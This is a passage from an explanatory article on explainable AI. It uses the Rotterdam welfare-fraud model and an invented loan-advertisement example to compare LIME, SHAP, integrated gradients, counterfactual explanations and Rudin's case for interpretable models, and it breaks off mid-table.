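# Explainable AI and black-box decision systems: what explanations can and cannot reveal

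## What makes a decision system a black box, and what explaining it can mean

Explainable AI is a research field that develops methods for showing why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. It studies black boxes, which are decision systems that turn inputs into outputs through a process that the person seeking an explanation cannot see, because it is secret, too complex to follow, or both. In the 1970s, the medical program MYCIN could already show which of its rules had led to a diagnosis, but people had written those rules by hand, whereas modern models learn theirs from data.

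### How a trained model reaches an output

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Outsiders know this system unusually well because the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, analyzed it and published the results with the magazine WIRED in 2023.

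The model took in 315 inputs about each person, including age, gender, neighborhood, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on the person's appearance. It used 500 decision trees to turn these into a risk score between 0 and 1. A decision tree is a branching set of questions ("Is your gender female?") in which each answer determines the next question, until the person reaches an end point with a number. Each tree had up to nine questions and corrected errors left by the trees before it. The model added up the 500 numbers and rescaled the sum to give the score.

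A training algorithm, rather than a person, chose those questions. It went through the records of people the city had already investigated, each labeled "fraud" or "no fraud", and looked for patterns that separated the two groups. Training tries to increase a quantity called the model's objective, which here is the agreement between the scores and the labels. A neural network learns in a similar way but contains no questions. It multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes them through a simple function, and repeats this layer after layer. Large networks have billions of weights, and training adjusts each one in whichever direction improves the objective.

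A system's builders know the data, the objective and the training procedure, and they can print out every weight, but they may not be able to explain what the weights amount to. According to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), a paper on how victims of AI errors could prove their case, even experts who have the source code, the trained parameters and the datasets find it difficult or impossible to see how these combine into a decision. The trade magazine Computer Weekly similarly quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026 as saying that it is often hard to predict, "even for developers", why general-purpose models behave as they do.

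### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

Much of the later literature starts from a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, which traced opacity to three sources. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) summarizes them: a company or state may hide the system on purpose, the person examining it may lack the training to read code, or the calculation may run over so many dimensions at once that it does not match the way people reason, however well trained they are.

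Rotterdam had all three. Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years on records requests across Europe, and of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over its model. The city refused to release the training data, but the reporters got it because officials had accidentally left it in the code behind some charts. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes American agencies that regularly refuse such requests by citing trade secrets. By then, Michigan had run a fraud-detection system with a 93 percent error rate for ten years, and a lawyer fighting its decisions still did not know whether his side had ever seen the actual algorithm.

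Most people on welfare lack the expertise to make use of a model file, and Lighthouse Reports itself had ten outside specialists review its experiment. Even city officials did not understand all of the model's inputs. One input recorded each person's language as a number, and officials admitted that they did not understand the code 0, although many people had it and those people were overrepresented in the high-risk group.

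Even with the file and the specialists, the reporters still faced the model's complexity. They could in principle trace any person through as many as 4,500 questions, but that would not have told them how being a parent, for example, affects a score, because the effect of one answer depends on the others. To find out, they had to run made-up people through the model. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the general point that someone competent to understand a machine in principle may be unable to in practice, because it has too many weights and connections to go through.

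The sources of opacity matter because they call for different remedies. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a fairly simple statistical model protected as a trade secret. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access, so a law forcing disclosure would solve most of the problem. The same law applied to a large neural network would only produce a very long list of numbers. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between proprietary models, which people without access cannot understand, and models so complex that nobody can understand them, including their owners.

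### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Researchers generally credit DARPA, the US military's research agency, with naming the field of explainable AI. DARPA also gave the field its first large funding program. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a slide presentation to prospective contractors, Gunning (2016) listed questions a user might ask a system, starting with "Why did you do that?" and including when it fails and when to trust it. DARPA expected to spend about $800,000 to $2 million a year on each team until 2021. The program started in May 2017 with eleven teams building systems and one studying the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, say that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted people to be able to understand systems through effective explanations,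 and wanted to draw on what psychologists know about explanation.

DARPA wanted explanations to serve users who must decide whether to rely on a system's output, not the people affected by the decision. Its examples were an intelligence analyst sorting through recommendations, many of them false alarms, and an operator sending out autonomous vehicles.

Developers use explanations to find faults, so that they can drop a bad input or repair the training data. Rotterdam changed its selection of inputs four times before it gave up on the model. People affected by a decision want explanations so that they can contest it, and in some places they have a legal right to reasons. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor whom Feathers interviewed, points out that people cannot challenge a cut in benefits unless they can pinpoint the reason for it. In Rotterdam, external auditors found that residents could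 not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them at all, according to a story from the WIRED series that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished.

Regulators check whether a system complies with the law. In Rotterdam's system, they might focus on the roughly 20 inputs that dealt with language, since the Netherlands' human rights institute regards selecting people as high risk by language as indirect discrimination by origin. Scientists hope to learn about the world from a model that predicts it well, but it is disputed whether they need to see inside the model to do so. The philosopher Emily Sullivan, whom *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* cites, argues that the real obstacle to scientific understanding is "link uncertainty", a shortage of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models, rather than the model's complexity.

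No single explanation will suit all these people. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) observes that the detail a developer needs can overwhelm a layperson, while a version simple enough for the layperson may not satisfy a regulator. The paper also lists five purposes that explanations serve. One is to get people to accept and adopt a system, which an explanation can do without being true.

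### Four meanings of "why did it do that?"

Someone who asks why a car is red could be told that it reflects light of about 625 to 740 nanometers, that someone painted it, or that the dealer had no other color. Besold and Uckelman, who give this example, hold that each answer can be a good explanation for somebody, depending on what that person wants to know and do. The same is true of answers to DARPA's opening question. Suppose the Rotterdam model has put a 25-year-old mother in the top 10 percent, the group that the city referred for investigation. She can ask why in at least four senses.

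*The input question* is which inputs affected this output. Lighthouse Reports answered it by copying the data, changing one input for everybody, keeping the rest fixed and comparing the scores. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. Keeping the other inputs fixed is essential for isolating the effect of one. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the reporters changed only parenthood, the factor for parents of one child was 1.09. Much of the gap came from other inputs that tend to go with having children, such as having been in a relationship.

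*The mechanism question* is which internal steps computed the output. For the young mother, the complete answer is 500 paths through 500 trees, a sum and a rescaling, which is useless to her. In a neural network, the steps are activations, the unlabeled internal numbers the network produces while processing an input. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic report on their site, Transformer Circuits Thread, that networks often seem to pack many unrelated concepts into a single neuron. Someone who reads one neuron's activation may therefore not know which concept it stands for.

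*The training question* is what in training produced those steps. Rotterdam's training data included 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880. So at her end of the scale, the input that mattered most was based on a few dozen cases. Many people had also entered the data through anonymous tips or sweeps of particular groups, so the algorithm could easily have learned whom the city tended to suspect rather than who committed fraud. Lighthouse Reports thought this very likely but could not measure it because the city withheld the labels. For neural networks, the training question is hard to answer even with full records. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of the learning process from the opacity of the predictions. It attributes the first partly to traits that training shares with complex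 systems in nature, such as sensitivity to small differences in starting conditions.

*The objective question* is what the operator (the company or agency that runs the system) chose to have it achieve. Rotterdam's "fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate deceit. Because the city ranked people and took the top tenth, some would always be candidates for investigation, however honest the population was. Neither fact appears in the 500 trees, so a person could answer the input and mechanism questions perfectly without learning either one.

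All four questions are about the system rather than the world. Martens and colleagues contrast "why did the system deny me credit" with "why am I not credit-worthy", and note that even data scientists with experience in causal inference confuse the two. In Rotterdam, the city's own evaluation found the model only 50 percent better than random selection at predicting fraud, so the reasons behind a high score were weak evidence that anyone had broken a rule.

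### Faithful, plausible, post-hoc, interpretable

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on the distinction because an explanation can easily be one without the other. For example, developers can train a second program on explanations that people have written and have it produce a fluent paragraph for each of the model's decisions, with no guarantee that the paragraph matches the computation. A judge who reads such a paragraph next to a reoffending score will take it for the model's actual reasoning, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

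People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it more closely, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when meaningful words were highlighted, and their decisions would improve, though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Faithfulness therefore needs its own tests, which are described later. The results will be a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the computation, so it loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, than keep proving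 that no method is perfect.

A true explanation of a whole model can mislead about a single decision, and vice versa. In the Rotterdam model, age was the most important input overall, with nearly three times the impact of the next, but older people scored lower. If the model flagged a man of 60, it was probably because of other inputs and despite his age.

Finally, there are two ways to get an explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after training to a model that wasn't designed to be understood. Martens and colleagues find it ironic that the remedy for a complex algorithm is so often another complex algorithm. The other way is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. One of Rotterdam's trees, with its nine questions, would qualify, but not 500 of them added together. A claim that a model is interpretable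 still needs checking. For example, some researchers treated attention, which sets how much each word counts when a language model processes the others, as a built-in explanation, until later experiments cast doubt on how faithfully it reflected the model's calculation.

Researchers hold five main views on how, or whether, to explain a black box. Some explain the finished model from outside, by working out how its output depends on its inputs. Rudin and others reply that people should use only models they can interpret when the stakes are high. Another group looks inside the neural network and tries to work out what its activations represent. With language models, a shortcut is to ask the model for its reasons or read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Others think we shouldn't be asking for explanations, since people can justifiably rely on a system they do not understand if testing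 shows that it behaves well.

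## The case for explaining a finished model from its inputs and outputs

Explaining a finished model from outside means changing its inputs and comparing the outputs, or calculating from its weights how quickly the output changes as each input changes. Lighthouse Reports did a basic version of this in Rotterdam by changing one input at a time. Four methods from 2016 and 2017 turned the idea into general procedures: LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations.

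### Why leave the model alone

The main argument for explaining a finished model is that developers don't have to give up accuracy to get an explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, give the example of a program that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. A model simple enough to read would get many sentences wrong, because English has too many words for a short list of rules to cover and words change each other's meaning, as "not" does with "bad". Ribeiro and his colleagues would rather let developers use whatever model predicts best and require only that the explanation be simple. The explanation can be simple because it can deal with one decision at a time. It is easy to show why a large sentiment model rated "This is not bad" as positive, even though nobody can describe everything the model does.

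Using a separate explanation method also lets developers fit the explanation to the reader. Ribeiro and his colleagues mention one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user worked through 29,050. The developer of an interpretable model has to decide before training how detailed the explanation will be, whereas a separate method can produce a short explanation for one person and a long one for another. It also lets the developer swap in a better model later without teaching everyone a new kind of explanation. The explanation can use different inputs from the model's. Many language models turn words into long strings of numbers, but LIME can still give its results in words.

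Some of these methods need only queries, in which the user sends inputs and reads the outputs. This matters to companies that use models they did not build. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 percent of firms were using AI and that about a third of the uses came from third parties. A bank that rents a model, or an outside auditor, may have no way to look inside it.

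Explanations built from a model's inputs and outputs can also expose faults that accuracy tests miss. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a model to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It got 94 percent right on posts held back from training. But explanations of its predictions on individual posts showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the model got only 57.3 percent right, not much better than chance. The researchers also trained a second model after removing many of the misleading words. It did worse on the held-back posts (88.6 percent) but better on the web pages (69 percent), so anyone choosing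 by accuracy on the held-back posts would have picked the model that did worse on the web pages.

The fault was easy to recognize once someone saw it, because a message header has nothing to do with religion. The same is true of another model in the paper. The researchers deliberately trained it on photos where every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and LIME highlighted the snow. Explanations like these are less decisive when the model relies on an input that does help it predict, but that people might not want it to use.

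Ribeiro and his colleagues don't claim that their approach is always best. They accept that law or ethics may sometimes require an exact explanation, and that an interpretable model may be preferable where it predicts just as well.

### Two models for one loan advertisement

An invented example shows what each method does. Suppose a lender advertises high-interest loans through a targeting system, which is a system that chooses which message, advertisement or post each person sees. A model scores how likely each person is to respond. It has two inputs: N is 1 if the person browses late at night and 0 if not, and D is 1 if the person has searched for help with debt and 0 if not. The system shows the advertisement to anyone who scores 0.25 or above. Here are two models it might be using:

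*f* = 0.05 + 0.10N + 0.10D + 0.30ND

*g* = 0.05 + 0.25N + 0.25D

| Late-night browsing (N) | Search for debt help (D) | Score under *f* | Score under *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A woman who did both scores 0.55 under either model and sees the advertisement. But under *g*, either habit alone is enough to get the advertisement. Under *f*, most of her score comes from the last term, which counts only when both inputs are 1, so the system shows the advertisement only to people who have done both. A regulator worried about lenders singling out people in distress would want to know which model was running.

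If the model has two yes-or-no inputs, anyone who can query it can get all four scores. With 30 such inputs there are more than a billion combinations, so an explanation has to summarize the scores, and each method does so differently.

### Copying the model near one person

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the black box with a simple model that only has to be right for cases close to the one in question. It needs queries and nothing else. The software makes many altered versions of the case by switching some inputs off, sends each version to the black box and records the score. It then fits a simple formula to those scores, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and gives more weight to versions that are closer to the original. In symbols, it looks for the copy *h* that minimizes

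$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-h(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(h)$$

where *x* is the original case, *z* is each altered version in turn, π is the weight for closeness, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the copy short, for instance by allowing no more than ten inputs.

The chapter *LIME* in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning applies the method to a spam filter for YouTube comments. The filter gave the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 0.99 probability of being spam. When the software deleted words at random, the probability fell to 0.17 for versions without "channel!" and stayed at 0.99 for versions with it. LIME therefore put all the weight on that word.

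For the woman in the loan example there are only four versions to try. If all four count equally, the copy of *f* that fits best is

−0.025 + 0.25N + 0.25D

so LIME gives 0.25 to each input. If only the woman herself and the two people who differ from her in one input count, the best copy is

−0.25 + 0.40N + 0.40D

and each input gets 0.40. Both figures are correct answers to slightly different questions. Under *f*, an input adds 0.10 when the other is absent and 0.40 when it is present. The average of the two is 0.25, while 0.40 is what the woman's score would actually lose if she dropped one of her habits. Under *g*, LIME gives 0.25 to each input however the versions are weighted, because *g* is already a weighted sum.

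So whether LIME distinguishes the two models depends on how wide a neighborhood around the woman it uses. Users often leave this choice to the software. According to Molnar's chapter, the default width in the Python version for tabular data is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and Molnar wonders where the 0.75 came from. In his example, different widths make the same input's effect positive, negative or zero. He considers this the biggest problem with LIME and can only advise users to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense. In *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME*, Porcari, Breschi and Formentin also complain about the lack of systematic guidelines and propose a way to tune the width automatically.

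LIME can measure how well its copy fits, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing this to the user, which is a partial safeguard. With equal weights, the copy of *f* is off by 0.075 on every combination, including the woman's own, which it scores at 0.475. The copy of *g* is exact. A careful reader would at least learn that *f* does something a weighted sum can't capture. But the second copy of *f* fits its three points perfectly, so its measured fit would not show this, even though it assigns a score of −0.25 to someone with neither habit.

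The choice of what to switch off limits LIME too. For photos, the software usually grays out patches of the image. Ribeiro and his colleagues point out that this can't explain a model that labels every sepia photo "retro", because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain a score by approximating it as the sum of a starting value and one number for each input, called an attribution. To determine which attributions were right, they used Shapley values from game theory. These values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divide a group's earnings among members who contributed different amounts. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), treats the inputs as the members and the score as the earnings.

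The calculation starts from a baseline, such as a person with neither habit, who scores 0.05. It adds the inputs one at a time and records how far the score moves at each step. Under *f*, adding N first raises the score by 0.10, and adding D then raises it by another 0.40. In the other order, D gets the 0.10 and N gets the 0.40. SHAP averages the two orders, so each input gets 0.25. Under *g*, each input adds 0.25 in either order, so SHAP gives the same result.

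With more inputs there are more orders to average over, and the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the full set of inputs, *S* is the group of inputs added before input *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the inputs in *S* are known. The term in brackets is the change in score when *i* is added to *S*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

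Lundberg and Lee base their case for SHAP on a theorem that only Shapley values meet three conditions. First, the attributions and the starting value must add up exactly to the model's score, which they call local accuracy. Second, an input that is absent from the case must get an attribution of zero. Third, if a developer changes the model so that an input contributes the same or more, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution must not fall. LIME with equal weights fails the first condition, since its copy of the model gives the woman 0.475, which differs from the model's score.

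Lundberg and Lee also found a practical method, Kernel SHAP, which needs only queries to the model. It fits a copy much as LIME does, but with weights that yield Shapley values and make the copy exact for both the original case and the baseline. Applied to *f*, Kernel SHAP gives 0.05 + 0.25N + 0.25D, which is the formula for *g*. Someone who reads this explanation as a description of how the model works will believe that the lender is running *g*.

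Users also need to choose the baseline carefully. Most models can't accept a missing input, so the software has to substitute something. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the average prediction over cases that share the known inputs, and usually simplify this by treating the inputs as independent. According to the documentation for an R package on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, users should supply a sample of background data, or a single row of "off" values if the data have a natural one. The loan calculation used an "off" row. Suppose the user instead supplied a background in which all four combinations were equally common. The average score under *f* would be 0.225 and each input would get 0.1625, while under *g* the average would be 0.30 and each input would get 0.125. The numbers now differ between the models because the comparison is with the average person, but they still don't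 show that the inputs under *f* work mainly in combination. Later extensions of SHAP can show this by giving a separate number for each pair of inputs, though a model with 315 inputs, like Rotterdam's, has 49,455 pairs.

Integrated gradients is another way to divide up the score, designed for neural networks. A gradient is the rate at which the output rises as one input increases slightly. Computing it normally requires access to the network itself, not just the ability to query it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explain why the gradient at the case itself isn't enough. Suppose an output climbs from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. For a case where the input is 2, the gradient is zero, which would suggest that the input made no difference. In the loan example, the gradient instead overstates the inputs' contribution.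 At the woman's position under *f*, it is 0.40 for each input, or 0.80 in total, although she scores only 0.50 more than the baseline.

The solution is to average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline *b* to the case *x*, and multiply by how much the input changed:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), N and D both equal α. The gradient of *f* with respect to N is 0.10 + 0.30α, which rises from 0.10 to 0.40 and averages 0.25. The gradient with respect to D is the same. Under *g*, both gradients are 0.25 all along the line, so integrated gradients can't distinguish the models either. A computer approximates the average by taking steps along the line. Twenty steps would give 0.2575 here, and Sundararajan and his colleagues find that 20 to 300 are usually enough to come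 within 5 percent of the exact value.

Integrated gradients needs much less computation than SHAP for large inputs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so SHAP would need 10,000 calls to the network to follow a single order of inputs. But integrated gradients has to pass through points like N = 0.5, which don't correspond to any real person. It is also useless for a model such as Rotterdam's, because the score from a set of decision trees moves in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

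Sundararajan and colleagues say they chose their method by its mathematical properties because they could not think of a good way to test it. For example, one could erase the pixels with the highest attributions and see whether the score falls, but it might fall only because the network had never seen such a strange image. They instead set conditions that any attribution should meet. One is that if changing a single input changes the output, that input must get some credit. Another is that two networks that always give the same outputs for the same inputs must get the same attributions, however differently they are built. This condition rules out some rival methods that pass credit backward through the layers. It also follows naturally from explaining a model from outside, since it makes the explanation depend only on which outputs the model gives for which inputs.

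Such conditions rule out some methods but leave more than one. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients was unique, so Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, supplied new sets of conditions that do single it out within a class of methods. SHAP has its own uniqueness theorem, and the two methods can disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that is 1, because it stays the smaller of the two as both rise from the baseline. Shapley values split the credit equally, because raising either input alone leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and his colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

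They did find the method useful for catching errors. In a network that predicted whether molecules would be active against a biological target, several atoms got identical attributions even though they were bonded to different neighbors. This led the researchers to a design flaw that kept the network from properly combining information about atoms and bonds. In a network that classified questions, they found that the name "charles" had become a sign of a yes-or-no question. But they concede in closing that they have not addressed how inputs interact or what logic the network follows, and *f* and *g* differ only in how their inputs interact.

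### Finding the smallest change that reverses the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) starts from what the person affected by a decision might want to do. In its example, a bank refuses someone a loan because they earn £30,000, and tells them it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. A counterfactual explanation like this one states the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision.

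To find one, Wachter and her colleagues turn training around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas here the computer holds the weights fixed and adjusts the inputs. It looks for an altered case *x′* that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalizes a score far from the target, *y′*, and the second penalizes distance from the original case. The computer keeps raising λ, which gives the first term more weight, until the score is close enough to *y′*. This search uses gradients, but others can find counterfactuals just by querying the model.

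For the loan advertisement, trying each combination of inputs is enough to find the counterfactual explanations. Under *f*, removing either input lowers the woman's score from 0.55 to 0.15, so the system would no longer show her the advertisement. This gives two counterfactual explanations, one for each habit. Under *g*, removing one input leaves her score at 0.30, still above the cutoff, so both must be removed to change the decision. The counterfactuals therefore distinguish two models that look identical under SHAP and integrated gradients, with a zero baseline.

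They do this only because the cutoff lies between 0.15 and 0.30. If the system showed the advertisement at 0.35 or above, removing one input would be enough under both models, while a cutoff of 0.10 would require removing both inputs under both models. A counterfactual explanation shows precisely how to reach one boundary but very little about the rest of the model.

Wachter and her colleagues see this restraint as an advantage. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and they argue that none of these requires the model's internal logic. People can hold about seven items in working memory, while a modern network may have more than ten million weights. In their view, attributions from a simple local copy don't solve this problem. Different copies can give very different weights to the same input, as LIME does in the loan example,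 and nobody had worked out how to explain this to a layperson, whereas a statement that begins "If your income had been £45,000" doesn't need that caveat.

The argument for counterfactuals most likely to persuade companies is that they need not disclose the source code, the weights, the full list of inputs or anyone else's data, so an operator can give reasons for individual decisions without publishing its model. Wachter and her colleagues argued in 2017 that the EU's data protection law did not give people a legally binding right to an explanation, because the only passage that mentions one is not binding. They proposed that companies could provide counterfactuals anyway, for both favorable and unfavorable decisions.

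Which change is smallest depends on how distance is measured. The paper shows this with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The researchers asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With an ordinary measure of distance, the computer tended to change grades, which have a narrow range, and produced impossible averages such as 8.4 and −1.6. The researchers then divided each change by how much that input typically varies from person to person and added up the absolute values, which favors changing only a few inputs. With this measure, the explanations changed the exam score but not the grades.

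For both of the Black students in the paper's table, the explanation also changed their race to white. No white student's explanation mentioned race. A counterfactual can provide evidence of discrimination, because if the closest change includes race, the prediction for that person depends on race. But it can't rule out discrimination, because it describes only one way of reaching a different result, and race may have mattered even if that change doesn't include it. Wachter and her colleagues conclude that large-scale statistics are a better tool for finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

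A true counterfactual can still be unhelpful. It might name only a fact that the person cannot change, such as their age, when they had another option. The paper recommends giving people several different explanations. *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations (DiCE) for ML*, a page on a Microsoft software library, likewise proposes that a good set should be varied and contain only changes that are feasible for the person. A counterfactual can also describe the model accurately but be bad advice. Under *f*, the woman in the loan advertisement example could avoid such advertisements by no longer searching for help with her debts.

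Counterfactuals also work better for tabular data than for images. In a photo, the smallest change that alters the output is often a scattering of pixel adjustments that people can barely see. Researchers had already studied these changes, called adversarial perturbations, as a way to fool image classifiers, and Wachter and her colleagues describe them as counterfactuals.

### Which methods people use

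SHAP and LIME are the standard choices in 2025 and 2026 for explaining individual predictions from tables of data. Molnar's page for the book *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP* calls SHAP the most popular method in explainable AI. Molnar is selling the book, but other sources are consistent with the claim. In *Black-box Model Interpretation*, a lecture for engineering students at New York University, Silva (2025) teaches both as ways to explain any type of model, along with a method that plots the average effect of one input. Porcari and colleagues criticize LIME but also describe it as popular. None of these sources counts users. Both methods have free software for Python and R, which probably accounts for some of their success.

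Integrated gradients works only on models with gradients, but it is a common choice for neural networks. In 2023, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn still regarded it as state of the art among methods that use a baseline. Several software libraries produce counterfactual explanations, mostly for tables of data. All four methods are awkward to apply to large language models, which may take in thousands of words and produce a long text instead of a single score.

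### Questions about inputs, and a question about the operator

The woman in the loan example might ask what raised her score above that of someone who did neither thing, how sensitive her score is to small changes in her habits, or what would have stopped the advertisement. SHAP and integrated gradients answer the first question, LIME with a narrow neighborhood answers the second, and counterfactuals answer the third. She could be misled if she took the answer to one question as the answer to another. For example, if she learned that each habit contributed 0.25, she might assume, wrongly under *f*, that dropping one would lower her score to 0.30 and that she would still get the advertisement.

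All of these are versions of the input question, and experiments and theorems have to settle whether the methods answer it faithfully for real models. Even perfect answers would leave open the objective question, which here is why the operator wanted these responses. Suppose a debt charity used the same model and cutoff to decide who should see an offer of free advice. The inputs, scores, boundary, attributions and counterfactuals would all stay the same, but the charity would be trying to help people in difficulty, while the original operator wants to sell them expensive loans.

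## The case for using only models that people can read

In the loan example, SHAP and integrated gradients gave the same result for two models that treat people differently. If the lender had published its formula, *f* or *g*, anyone could have seen which one it was using without either method. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and others who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of using black boxes and explaining them afterward.

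### Is an explanation useless if it is sometimes wrong?

Rudin's best-known argument is that a post-hoc explanation must disagree with the model in some cases, because otherwise it could do the model's job and the operator could throw the model away. If the explanation agrees 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the people who receive it get a wrong account and don't know it. Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

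This argument works well against an explanation that is meant to copy the whole model, but many explanations cover only one decision. Under *f*, it is exactly true that the woman would not have seen the advertisement if she hadn't searched for help with debt. That statement leaves out too much to replace the model, but it is not wrong about her. Rudin counts omission as a separate fault, and shows two heat maps of the same photo, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". They look almost the same. Omissions can mislead people, but unlike the errors in a copy, they don't always do so.

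How much a 10 percent error rate matters also depends on the use. An explanation that is right nine times out of ten would be very helpful to a developer looking for faults, who can check each suspicion with a further test. Rudin comes close to conceding this when discussing a neural network for reading chest x-rays. The network had learned to rely on the word "portable", which appeared on the images and indicated the type of equipment. Rudin writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem. A defendant who is told why a model rated him dangerous usually can't run further tests, so for him the error rate is a serious objection.

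Rudin's stronger argument is that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. Models that predict re-arrest mostly use age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in the data. A copy that used race instead could predict the model's outputs fairly well, but it would wrongly indicate that the model predicted a defendant's re-arrest because he is black, when race was not an input to the model. Rudin thinks the newsroom ProPublica made this mistake in 2016, when it fitted a simple formula that included race to the scores from COMPAS, the risk tool used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

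Two of Rudin's objections concern the black box itself. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges are supposed to consider it themselves, but a judge who can't see the calculation may not know it was left out. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistyped 1 percent of these entries, more than half of the forms would contain an error.

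If a readable model is as accurate as a black box, there is no reason to accept even occasional false explanations. If it is less accurate, someone has to weigh wrong explanations against wrong decisions, and a black box that made much better decisions would be worth keeping. Rudin reports never having found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, so the case for using only readable models depends heavily on whether that experience is typical.

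### Rule lists, points scores and curves

The simplest readable models are rule lists. Rudin gives one that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest.
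4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS. A 22-year-old woman with two prior offenses can see that rule 2 applied to her, and that it would not have if she had been 24 or had only one prior offense. Without an expert's help, people can also see that the list predicts the arrest of every 19-year-old man, even one with no prior offenses, which they may well find unacceptable.

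The list looks like something a person made up, but CORELS chose it from an enormous number of possible lists by minimizing

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when the rule corrects at least 1 percent of the cases. Trying every list of rules could take longer than the age of the universe, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists at once. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

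A points score adds up small whole numbers, as doctors often do to estimate a patient's risk. Rudin's example has five items and predicts arrest within three years of release. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for having at least five, one for being 18 to 24 and one for a past arrest under a local ordinance, and loses one for being 40 or over. The total corresponds to a risk:

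| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
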